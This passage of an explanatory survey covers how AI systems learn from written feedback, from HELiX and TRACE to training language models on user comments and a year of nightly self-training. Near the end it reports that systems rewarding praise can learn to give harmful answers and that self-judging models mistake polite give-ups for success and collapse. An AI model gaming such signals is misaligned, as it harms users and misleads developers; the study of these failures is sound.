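The exponent of 3/4 comes from the margin HELiX allows for chance. Over T attempts, chance can raise the true hypothesis's total penalty above that of a false one by about √T, so HELiX must keep every hypothesis whose total is within β of the lowest, where β is about √T. The proof shows that a remaining hypothesis's estimate of the chosen action's reward can be off by more than ε on at most (3β/ε² + 1) × d attempts. Adding up the possible losses gives a regret of about √(dβT), and substituting √T for β gives √d × T^(3/4).

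The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many attempts. With a squared verifier like the one for the coin, β hardly grows and regret increases as √T, the usual rate for learning from rewards. Halving the average loss then takes four times as many attempts. So even when the dimension for text is no larger than for reward, the general guarantee gives a slower rate for text than for reward, unless the verifier has a helpful form such as the squared one.

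### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues built a practical version of HELiX in which a language model proposes three hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, each with its best action. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action has the top score under all three, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score. This version has no separate verifier because the researchers rely on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the feedback.

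They tested this version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, which kind. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to uncover the safe squares. The baseline used the same model to reason to one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX earned more reward than the baseline in both games, and by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also beat a version without step 3.

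HELiX used 4.02 times as many tokens (units of text) as the baseline in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The theorem doesn't explain the gain. With the constants in the proof, the limit on regret after 20 attempts is above 70 even in the easiest case, but an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 20 in that many attempts. The limit is lower than the maximum possible loss only after about 8,000 attempts. The games therefore support the general strategy of comparing several hypotheses, but they don't test the guarantee.

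The researchers also checked 10 Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals on about 96% of turns. But the language model can recover from a miss because it writes new hypotheses every turn, whereas the theoretical algorithm never restores one it has discarded. The proposals weren't always sensible. In one transcript, the model looks for a two-cell ship, although the paper describes only ships of three, four and five cells.

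### Do people meet the assumptions?

Feedback in both games came from the rules, so it was always accurate. People's comments are less reliable, and the guarantee is much more robust to some kinds of error than to others.

A rater's occasional slips, such as writing "too short" instead of "too long", do little harm because they cancel out, but a mistake the rater makes every time does not average out. Suppose a reader wants the complete plot, and values a complete summary at 1 and a shortened one at 0.4. The agent considers two hypotheses, "wants the complete plot" and "wants a short summary", and starts with complete summaries because they have the highest predicted reward. The reader finds them tiring because they are repetitive, but blames their length and calls 70% of them "too long". The verifier counts each "too long" against the first hypothesis and each "fine" against the second.

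The true hypothesis then has an average penalty of 0.7, and the false one 0.3. When HELiX's margin falls below 0.4, it discards the true hypothesis and writes shortened summaries from then on. It loses 0.6 on every attempt, or 600 over the next 1,000. Collecting more comments makes this mistake more certain. If the reader had written "too long" 30% of the time, the averages would be reversed and the agent would have kept the true hypothesis.

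Xu and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens when the true hypothesis's average penalty exceeds the lowest by up to Δ. Regret can then include an extra term proportional to √Δ × T, which never averages out. Ignoring constants, a Δ of 0.01 could add about 0.1 to regret per attempt, so even a small consistent bias can matter. In the example of the misdiagnosing reader, Δ is 0.4, which could add about 0.63 per attempt and makes the guarantee almost useless. If the rewards assigned by the reward mapping are also wrong by up to 0.05, the agent may lose another 0.1 per attempt.

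The verifier can also cause a consistent error when the rater makes none, for example by taking a rater's habitual politeness at face value. GPT-4o often mislabelled squares in the grid experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues. The frequency of these errors alone doesn't show whether the guarantee would hold, because that depends on whether they favour a false hypothesis.

The true hypothesis must also be among those the agent considers. A language model can describe almost anything a rater might want, but the practical version considers only three descriptions at a time. If a rater has no settled view or changes their mind halfway through, no fixed hypothesis is true of them.

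Finally, the proof assumes that the comment depends only on the current action, but people often judge an action against earlier ones, as they did when rating the virtual dog. A designer could include earlier attempts in the description of the action, but this would greatly increase the number of actions.

A pilot study can test whether comments are right on average. The designer gives raters a known goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and asks them to comment on a range of outputs. The verifier then scores the true goal and several plausible alternatives against each comment. If an alternative has a lower average penalty than the true goal for some kind of output, the designer should change the instructions or the verifier before training.

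### Where the dimension misleads

Xu and colleagues point out that their dimension doesn't provide a lower bound, the minimum regret that any algorithm must incur. A large dimension therefore doesn't prove that a task is hard. If every comment names the best action, the agent can act perfectly after reading one. But the dimension is infinite if the other actions' rewards can be anything, because the comment gives no information about them. The dimension is also infinite for random text, from which the agent can learn nothing. HELiX handles the easy case because step 3 doesn't require knowing the other actions' rewards.

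The mathematics example avoids this problem because every wrong solution is known to be worth 0. In other tasks, nobody can calculate the dimension when the hypotheses come from a language model. The researchers also leave open whether current models propose hypotheses that are varied enough, choose the best action under each, and score actions fairly.

### Learning what a signal means

HELiX must be able to interpret the comments from the start. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that isn't told what the feedback means. The agent might be controlling a prosthetic arm and receiving brain signals, or responding to a user's personal gestures. It simultaneously learns a policy π and a decoder that translates each signal into a reward.

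They make three assumptions. The signal contains information about whether the reward was 1 or 0, it depends on nothing else, and random actions usually fail. The agent looks for the policy and decoder that make its behaviour look as much better than random as possible. If V is the true average reward, the amount by which it looks better is

[V(π) − V(random)] × [average decoded reward after successes − average after failures]

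The assumption about random actions prevents the agent from reading every signal backwards. With 10 possible actions, one of them correct, random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The best policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and the worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the agent picks the correct policy and decoder. With two actions, both combinations score 0.5 and the agent can't tell success from failure. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same ambiguity between what a person wants and the exact opposite, which is resolved here by an assumption about the task.

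Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The agent guessed the digit and then saw an image of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without knowing what either meant. It reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for an agent that received the reward directly. They also proved that the regret of an online version grows as T^(2/3), slower than HELiX's T^(3/4), but the proof needs stricter assumptions.

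The requirement that the signal depend only on the reward rules out most comments, since a comment like "stop using bullet points" also depends on what the agent wrote. Later papers relax this requirement. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action, and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets it depend on the context, such as who the user is, while keeping the T^(2/3) rate. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps and a reward at the end. These methods still use the signal only to recover a reward, so they would discard any correction in a comment, which HELiX could use.

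### Testing an interpretation before trusting it

Two other analyses make different assumptions about what language adds. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) assume a teacher who responds to each action with an instruction that the action would have satisfied, and regret grows as √T. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which helps users choose a language model, treats language as an addition to comparisons. One unit of informative language lowers its upper bound on regret by one unit, while misleading language raises the bound by at most one. A user who misleads the system a little in every round would therefore raise the bound in every round.

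Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, deal with misread comments more directly. They assume that the user has a fixed set of requirements, such as a comedy from the 1990s. When a comment mentions a requirement, their algorithm, TRACE, makes several recommendations that meet it and adopts the requirement only if none of the replies contradicts it.

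Without usable suggestions, the number of requirements TRACE has to test grows with H, the number of possible requirements. With reliable suggestions, it grows with K / p, where K is the number of real requirements and p is the chance that an informative comment reveals a missing one. If H = 1,000, K = 5 and p = 0.5, then K / p is 10. The constants in the proofs narrow this gap, and the proofs guarantee a 95% chance of success within about 5,300 tests without suggestions and about 1,200 with them.

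On the film task from *LLF-Bench*, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when it could make up to 20 recommendations, while the best prompting method reached at most 42% with the same feedback. When Li and colleagues replaced half the suggestions with wrong ones, TRACE succeeded 60% of the time in its standard configuration, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted suggestions immediately.

These wrong suggestions didn't affect the part of TRACE that detects contradictions. Replacing that rule-based detector with a language model, in a version without suggestions, reduced the share of runs that found an acceptable answer at any point from 57% to 21%. The proofs assume that the detector never reports a false contradiction. If it reported one in 10% of replies, a real requirement would survive five tests only 59% of the time and 15 tests only 21% of the time. More testing therefore protects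 against false suggestions but makes false contradictions more damaging. Testing also can't correct the errors of a user who consistently names the wrong problem, because the same user answers the tests.

Identifying the requirements doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a travel-planning test, TRACE found all of a user's requirements 84% of the time with the small model Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

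## Training language models on written feedback

HELiX and TRACE store what they learn as a list of hypotheses or requirements and leave the language model unchanged. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets one in bullet points and replies "stop using bullet points". A chatbot can usually obey for the rest of the conversation, because the comment is still in its prompt. To change what the next user gets, the developer has to change the model's weights, which means turning the comment into a training signal.

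There are four main ways to do this, and each assumes something different about the person commenting.

| Route | What the model learns from "stop using bullet points" | What this assumes about the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | To write the revised summary straight away | The comment gives enough detail to fix a real fault, and other users would want the same fix |
| Predict the comment | To predict this comment from the request and the summary | Similar answers draw similar comments, even if the comments don't explain how to improve |
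| Condition and distil | To give each word of its summary the probability it would have had if the comment had come first | The comment is about this answer, and the user is right |
| Turn into a score | That this summary was bad | The verdict reflects the quality of the answer |

### Imitating a revision

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used the first route in 2023. If a revised answer is better than the original, the developer trains the model to give the revised answer to the original request, without the comment. This is simple, but the model learns nothing from failed revisions. It is also trained to reproduce every word of a successful revision, even words unrelated to the comment. If the summary without bullet points also leaves out a character, the model learns to leave out that character.

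In a recent version, a second model writes the comments. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, gave this model a user's earlier questions and a description of what the user wanted to know. They sampled several comments on each answer and trained the commenting model on the one that led to the best revision. The answering model then learned to write the revised answers directly. It scored 6.0% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with numerical rewards. Human judges preferred its answers in 44% of comparisons with the best earlier method and the earlier method's in 23%. Ordinary users aren't trained this way to write useful comments, so their comments would probably help less.

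### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* studies tasks where comments are available during training but not afterwards. The model answers a question, reads a comment and tries again, and a separate reward scores both attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve the second attempt without improving the first much, because the model learns to rely on comments it won't have later. The paper introduces two methods to improve the first attempt.

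The first method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to give its revised answer immediately. Unlike plain imitation, it also learns from revisions that fail, by giving each one a weight:

weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If first attempts are right 20% of the time, a correct revision has a weight of 0.8, so training makes it more likely, and a wrong one has a weight of −0.2, so training makes it less likely.

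A more common choice is to subtract the average reward of the revisions, but this fails when the comments are good. If revisions are right 95% of the time and the model writes eight of them, all eight are right 66% of the time. In those cases every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing, even though most of its first attempts still fail.

In theory, the weights also need a correction, because the model wrote the revisions after reading the comment and might rarely write them without it. The correction multiplies one ratio per token, the token's probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less likely without the comment, the result is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Small changes in wording can change this number greatly, which makes training unstable. The researchers got better results by leaving the correction out and accepting some bias.

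The second method, *feedback modelling*, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts and adds the task of predicting the comment:

objective = total reward + λ × log P(comment | question, answer)

This helps most when success is rare. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded about once in a thousand tries, so the reward alone gave it almost nothing to learn from. Every failed first attempt still received a comment, however. A model trained this way can also comment on its own drafts and revise them. In tests, this improved its answers further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

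The table shows how well each method did on first attempts. The two writing tests use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Comments in the conversation, ordinary training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
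| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Gains were largest on the puzzles and stories, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones. On two of the three puzzles, adding comments to the conversation without either new method worked no better than using the reward alone.

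All of the comments were written by a model, Qwen3-235B, rather than by people. It has about thirty times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, the model that received the comments, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge. Both methods also need a reward that doesn't depend on the comment, which ordinary conversations don't provide.

### Learning from a user's next message

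Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward. They take a request x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. Then they give the model the request again, this time with the user's message attached as guidance, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for token i, called its advantage, is

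Aᵢ = log [P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the model began a line with a bullet point, which had a probability of 0.40. When the user's comment, "stop using bullet points", is added to the request, that probability falls to 0.02. The advantage is log(0.02 / 0.40), or −3.0, so training makes bullet points less likely. A token whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 has an advantage of +1.1. Tokens that the comment doesn't affect have an advantage near zero, so in principle the method changes only what the user complained about. The method doesn't need to generate a new answer.

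In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model answers "yes" but adds a few more words, and the user complains. The complaint can count against the extra words but not the "yes".

An appendix to the paper connects this signal to the user's reward function. It makes two assumptions. The first is that users choose messages by a version of the Boltzmann rule, in which P(o | x) is how common a message usually is after this request:

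P(o | x, y) ∝ P(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o))

The second is that a model that reads the message updates its answer by Bayes' rule:

P(y | x, o) ∝ P(y | x) × P(o | x, y)

Averaged over the messages a user might send in reply to y, the advantage of the whole answer is then

average advantage = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average reward, and Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the messages that usually follow the request.

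The last term is a problem because it depends on the answer. Suppose a good summary and a bad one are equally likely, and users reply either "thanks" or "wrong". For the good summary, the reward is 2 with "thanks" and 0 with "wrong", so 88% of users say "thanks" and the average reward is 1.76. For the bad summary, the reward is −2 with "thanks" and 0 with "wrong", so 88% say "wrong" and the average reward is −0.24. Log Z is 1.43 for the good summary and −0.57 for the bad one, so both have an average advantage of 0.33, and under these assumptions training wouldn't favour the good summary.

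This happens because a Bayesian who hears "wrong" concludes that the answer was probably the bad one, which is not the inference the developer cares about. The actual prompt contains an instruction to use the message as guidance, so a capable model moves away from the bad answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions idealized, and the support for their method comes from the experiments.

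They started with about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of roughly 3% of the chats in WildChat, selected for signs of feedback. They removed about 6,000 that had no second message from the user, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 examples. The original answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' answers. The researchers also trained one model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

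| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After, selected chats | After, random chats | Qwen3-4B before | After, selected chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
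| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

After training on the selected chats, the larger Qwen model improved on every test, but the smaller one got worse at maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B improved slightly or stayed level. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers.

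The method can also adapt a model to one person's preferences. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, after 50 exchanges the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preferences. However, the judge was the same language model that simulated the user.

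### When the content of a comment doesn't help

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports less encouraging results. The researchers collected requests where the user had complained about the answer. These came from chats in WildChat or LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request, one from the request alone and one that also used the original answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one kind of answer or the other, on 20,000 conversations each time.

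| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exchanges written for testing, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

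Differences in the data explain some of the conflict with the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues. This study used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the complaints. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback. But WildFeedback also relies on automatic selection, and Kleine Buening and colleagues still saw gains on general requests with unselected chats.

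Imitation trains the model to reproduce every word of the new answer. If a user asks for a summary and then says "make it funny", the model learns that a plain request for a summary calls for jokes. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches models to guess at unspoken wishes, which would lower scores on WildBench because its requests already state clearly what the user wants. Self-distillation could have the same effect, but it adjusts the original answer one token at a time and mostly leaves alone the tokens that the feedback doesn't affect.

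The two studies also use different baselines. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare a trained model with the same model before training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compares training that uses the complaint with training on a stronger model's answers without the complaint. All four of its models trained with the complaint did better on MT-Bench than before training. Mistral rose from 3.09 to at least 5.86, and Vicuna from 6.09 to at least 6.68. For three of the four, most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, not from the complaints.

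The results are therefore closer than they first appear. In both studies, training on comments tended to help with simpler requests, and the losses were on harder ones. Qwen3-4B got worse at maths and coding, and so did Qwen3-8B when it learned from random chats. Running both methods with the same model, chats and tests would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the method.

### Which comments should change the default?

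A model that learns from "make it funny" has applied one user's wish to everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this with a system called SLIFT. (A different group developed TRACE.) SLIFT splits each message into separate points and compares each point with the original request:

- *Fix*: every fully valid answer would have to satisfy this point.
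- *Spec*: some valid answers satisfy it and others don't.
- *Null*: it gives no reliable way to improve the answer, for example because it is vague or asks for something new.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the whole plot, then replies to the summary, "It leaves out why she quit, stop using bullet points, and now write a poem about her." The complaint about the missing reason is a Fix, the instruction about bullet points is a Spec, and the request for a poem is a Null.

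Qwen3-8B sorted points from real conversations for its own training, and classified about 19% as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. A method that trains on whole messages would therefore use many points that shouldn't change the model's default behaviour.

SLIFT trains two small sets of extra weights on the same model. The first learns only from Fixes, using the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second learns from Specs. To answer a request, the first writes a draft. The second reads the request and the draft, then either keeps the draft or suggests a change, which the first makes in one more pass.

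The researchers tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, where Qwen3.6-Plus plays the users. The scores below are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fixes and Specs, full SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Putting Specs through the same training as Fixes lowered Ministral's score from 53.2 to 51.1, slightly below its score with Fixes alone. Without examples of when to leave a draft unchanged, Ministral's score on IFEval after training on real chats fell from 69.7 to 57.6. The full system changed at most 18% of drafts on any test.

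Training on real chats gave smaller gains. Ministral then beat the logged answers to new user requests only about one percentage point more often than before. One likely reason is lower-quality feedback, since an AI judge found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate the gains a developer can get from real conversations.

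### How learning from reactions breaks down over time

Most of these experiments train a model once or twice, but Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night for up to a year, in 127 runs. In the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score, the average reward on 50 test tasks, started at about 13 out of 100.

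Some runs judged the model's work by the true outcome. In others, the model judged its own work, or a second model, kept fixed during the run, judged it from the user's reaction.

| Judge | Score after 14 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
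| Separate reader, second version | 23 | Not tested |
| Separate reader, third version | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then lost most of their gains. The second version of the separate reader failed more abruptly. Some simulated users politely gave up, with messages such as "thank you so much for trying", and the reader misclassified these messages as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

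Kongsilp therefore built a third version that first checks whether a message is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, whether the verdict is favorable. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

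The four good runs then also declined, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their training examples were successes. These runs had only about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because once a model has collapsed, all the new examples it produces for training are failures. The first night is a better test, since all runs start at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model was trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less.

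A good reader can't make up for what the user doesn't know. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the third reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

On airline tasks, thanks even suggested that the task had failed. Before training, the reader found a satisfied customer in 6% of successful conversations and 30% of failed ones. If half of all tasks succeed, a conversation in which the reader finds a satisfied customer has only a 17% chance of success (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.30)).

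Learning from the true outcome didn't fully solve the problem either. About three quarters of the correct examples came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it wasn't trained on. There were only three runs of each kind, and no runs without training for comparison.

These models were very small and all the users were simulated. In the store, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase; at the start, they bought something in only 19% of test tasks. The third reader's instructions also included an example almost identical to one of the messages that had fooled the second, so its success in the store came partly on familiar material.

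### Silent users, new requests and mistaken users

Users who comment differ from those who leave without commenting. Suppose 1,000 users get summaries in bullet points, and 800 of them like the format. If 5% of those 800 comment and 50% of the other 200 do, the developer receives 40 favourable comments and 100 complaints. About 71% of the comments are negative, although 80% of users like the format.

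A developer who knew these reply rates could correct for them by counting each favourable comment as 20 users and each complaint as 2. The rates can't be calculated from the logs, because the logs don't show what the silent users thought. The developer could estimate them by asking a random sample of users for their opinion, including those who would normally leave without commenting.

The studies of real chats mostly do not address this problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped the 6,000 conversations without a second message. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, also discarded sessions with no follow-up. Long conversations then supply many of the examples, and people often continue a conversation because something is wrong. In the chats labelled by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 109 of 111 user messages from the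 fifth turn onwards contained feedback, and praise was rare.

The same study also found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. A system that rewards praised answers could therefore learn to give harmful ones.

A new request often doesn't evaluate the previous response. If the model writes an email and the user's next message is "What is 27 × 4?", the token advantages for the email stay near zero, as they should. But Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw weakly positive values after a change of subject, so the method may treat a dissatisfied user's moving on as mild approval. Related requests are harder to interpret. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words like "Hey" get strongly negative advantages. This is useful if the user always wanted a formal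 email, but misleading if they have just decided to send it to their manager as well.

Users can also be wrong. Suppose a summary correctly says that the woman quit, and a user who misread the story replies that she was fired. If this reply lowers the probability of "quit" from 0.90 to 0.30, the word's advantage is −1.1, and training makes a true statement less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good-faith feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, but they didn't test this.

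Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage by turning each comment into rules and comparing them with the rules the model would have generated without it. If the two sets are similar, the system can train the model directly on revised answers. If they differ a lot, the comment could be noise or valuable new knowledge, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. In that case, the system trains a separate critic, which suggests changes to a draft without altering the answering model. This should protect better against eccentric complaints than against mistakes that the user and the model share.

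An independent reward gives stronger protection against mistaken comments. When a mistaken comment leads to a wrong revision, training with the weighted self-distillation method makes that revision less likely if the reward is accurate.

### Choosing a route

1. Find out whether users can tell if an answer is right. If they can't, don't treat their reactions as evidence of success.
2. If an independent check exists, use it to reward answers and use the comments to speed up learning. Predicting comments is a good choice when first attempts almost always fail, and self-distillation when the model revises well.
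3. If no check exists, read a few hundred replies and sort them into requirements, preferences, new requests and polite remarks. Train the default behaviour only on requirements, and decide separately where each preference applies.
4. Give the model some of the comments and ask people to compare its revisions with the original answers, without knowing which is which. If the revisions aren't better, imitation and distillation have nothing useful to teach. A score is then the safer use of the comments, but only for clear verdicts.
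5. Train one model on the real comments and another on the same comments shuffled between conversations. If both improve equally, the content of the comments isn't responsible.
6. Start with a small update. Before each further round, check a sample of the new training examples by hand and test the model on hard tasks and on skills that users rarely mention.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
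| Second attempts improve but first attempts don't | The model uses comments in the prompt without learning from them |
| Scores rise on short requests and fall on long, detailed ones | The model applies some users' preferences to everyone |
| Users thank the model more often but checked results get worse | Users can't see the failures, or the system mistakes politeness for approval |
| The model improves for a few days and then declines | Failed attempts are entering the training data, or good examples are too scarce |
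| Performance falls on tasks that seldom appear in the training data | A few common tasks dominate the examples |
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests | The system rewards praise from people who wanted harmful answers |
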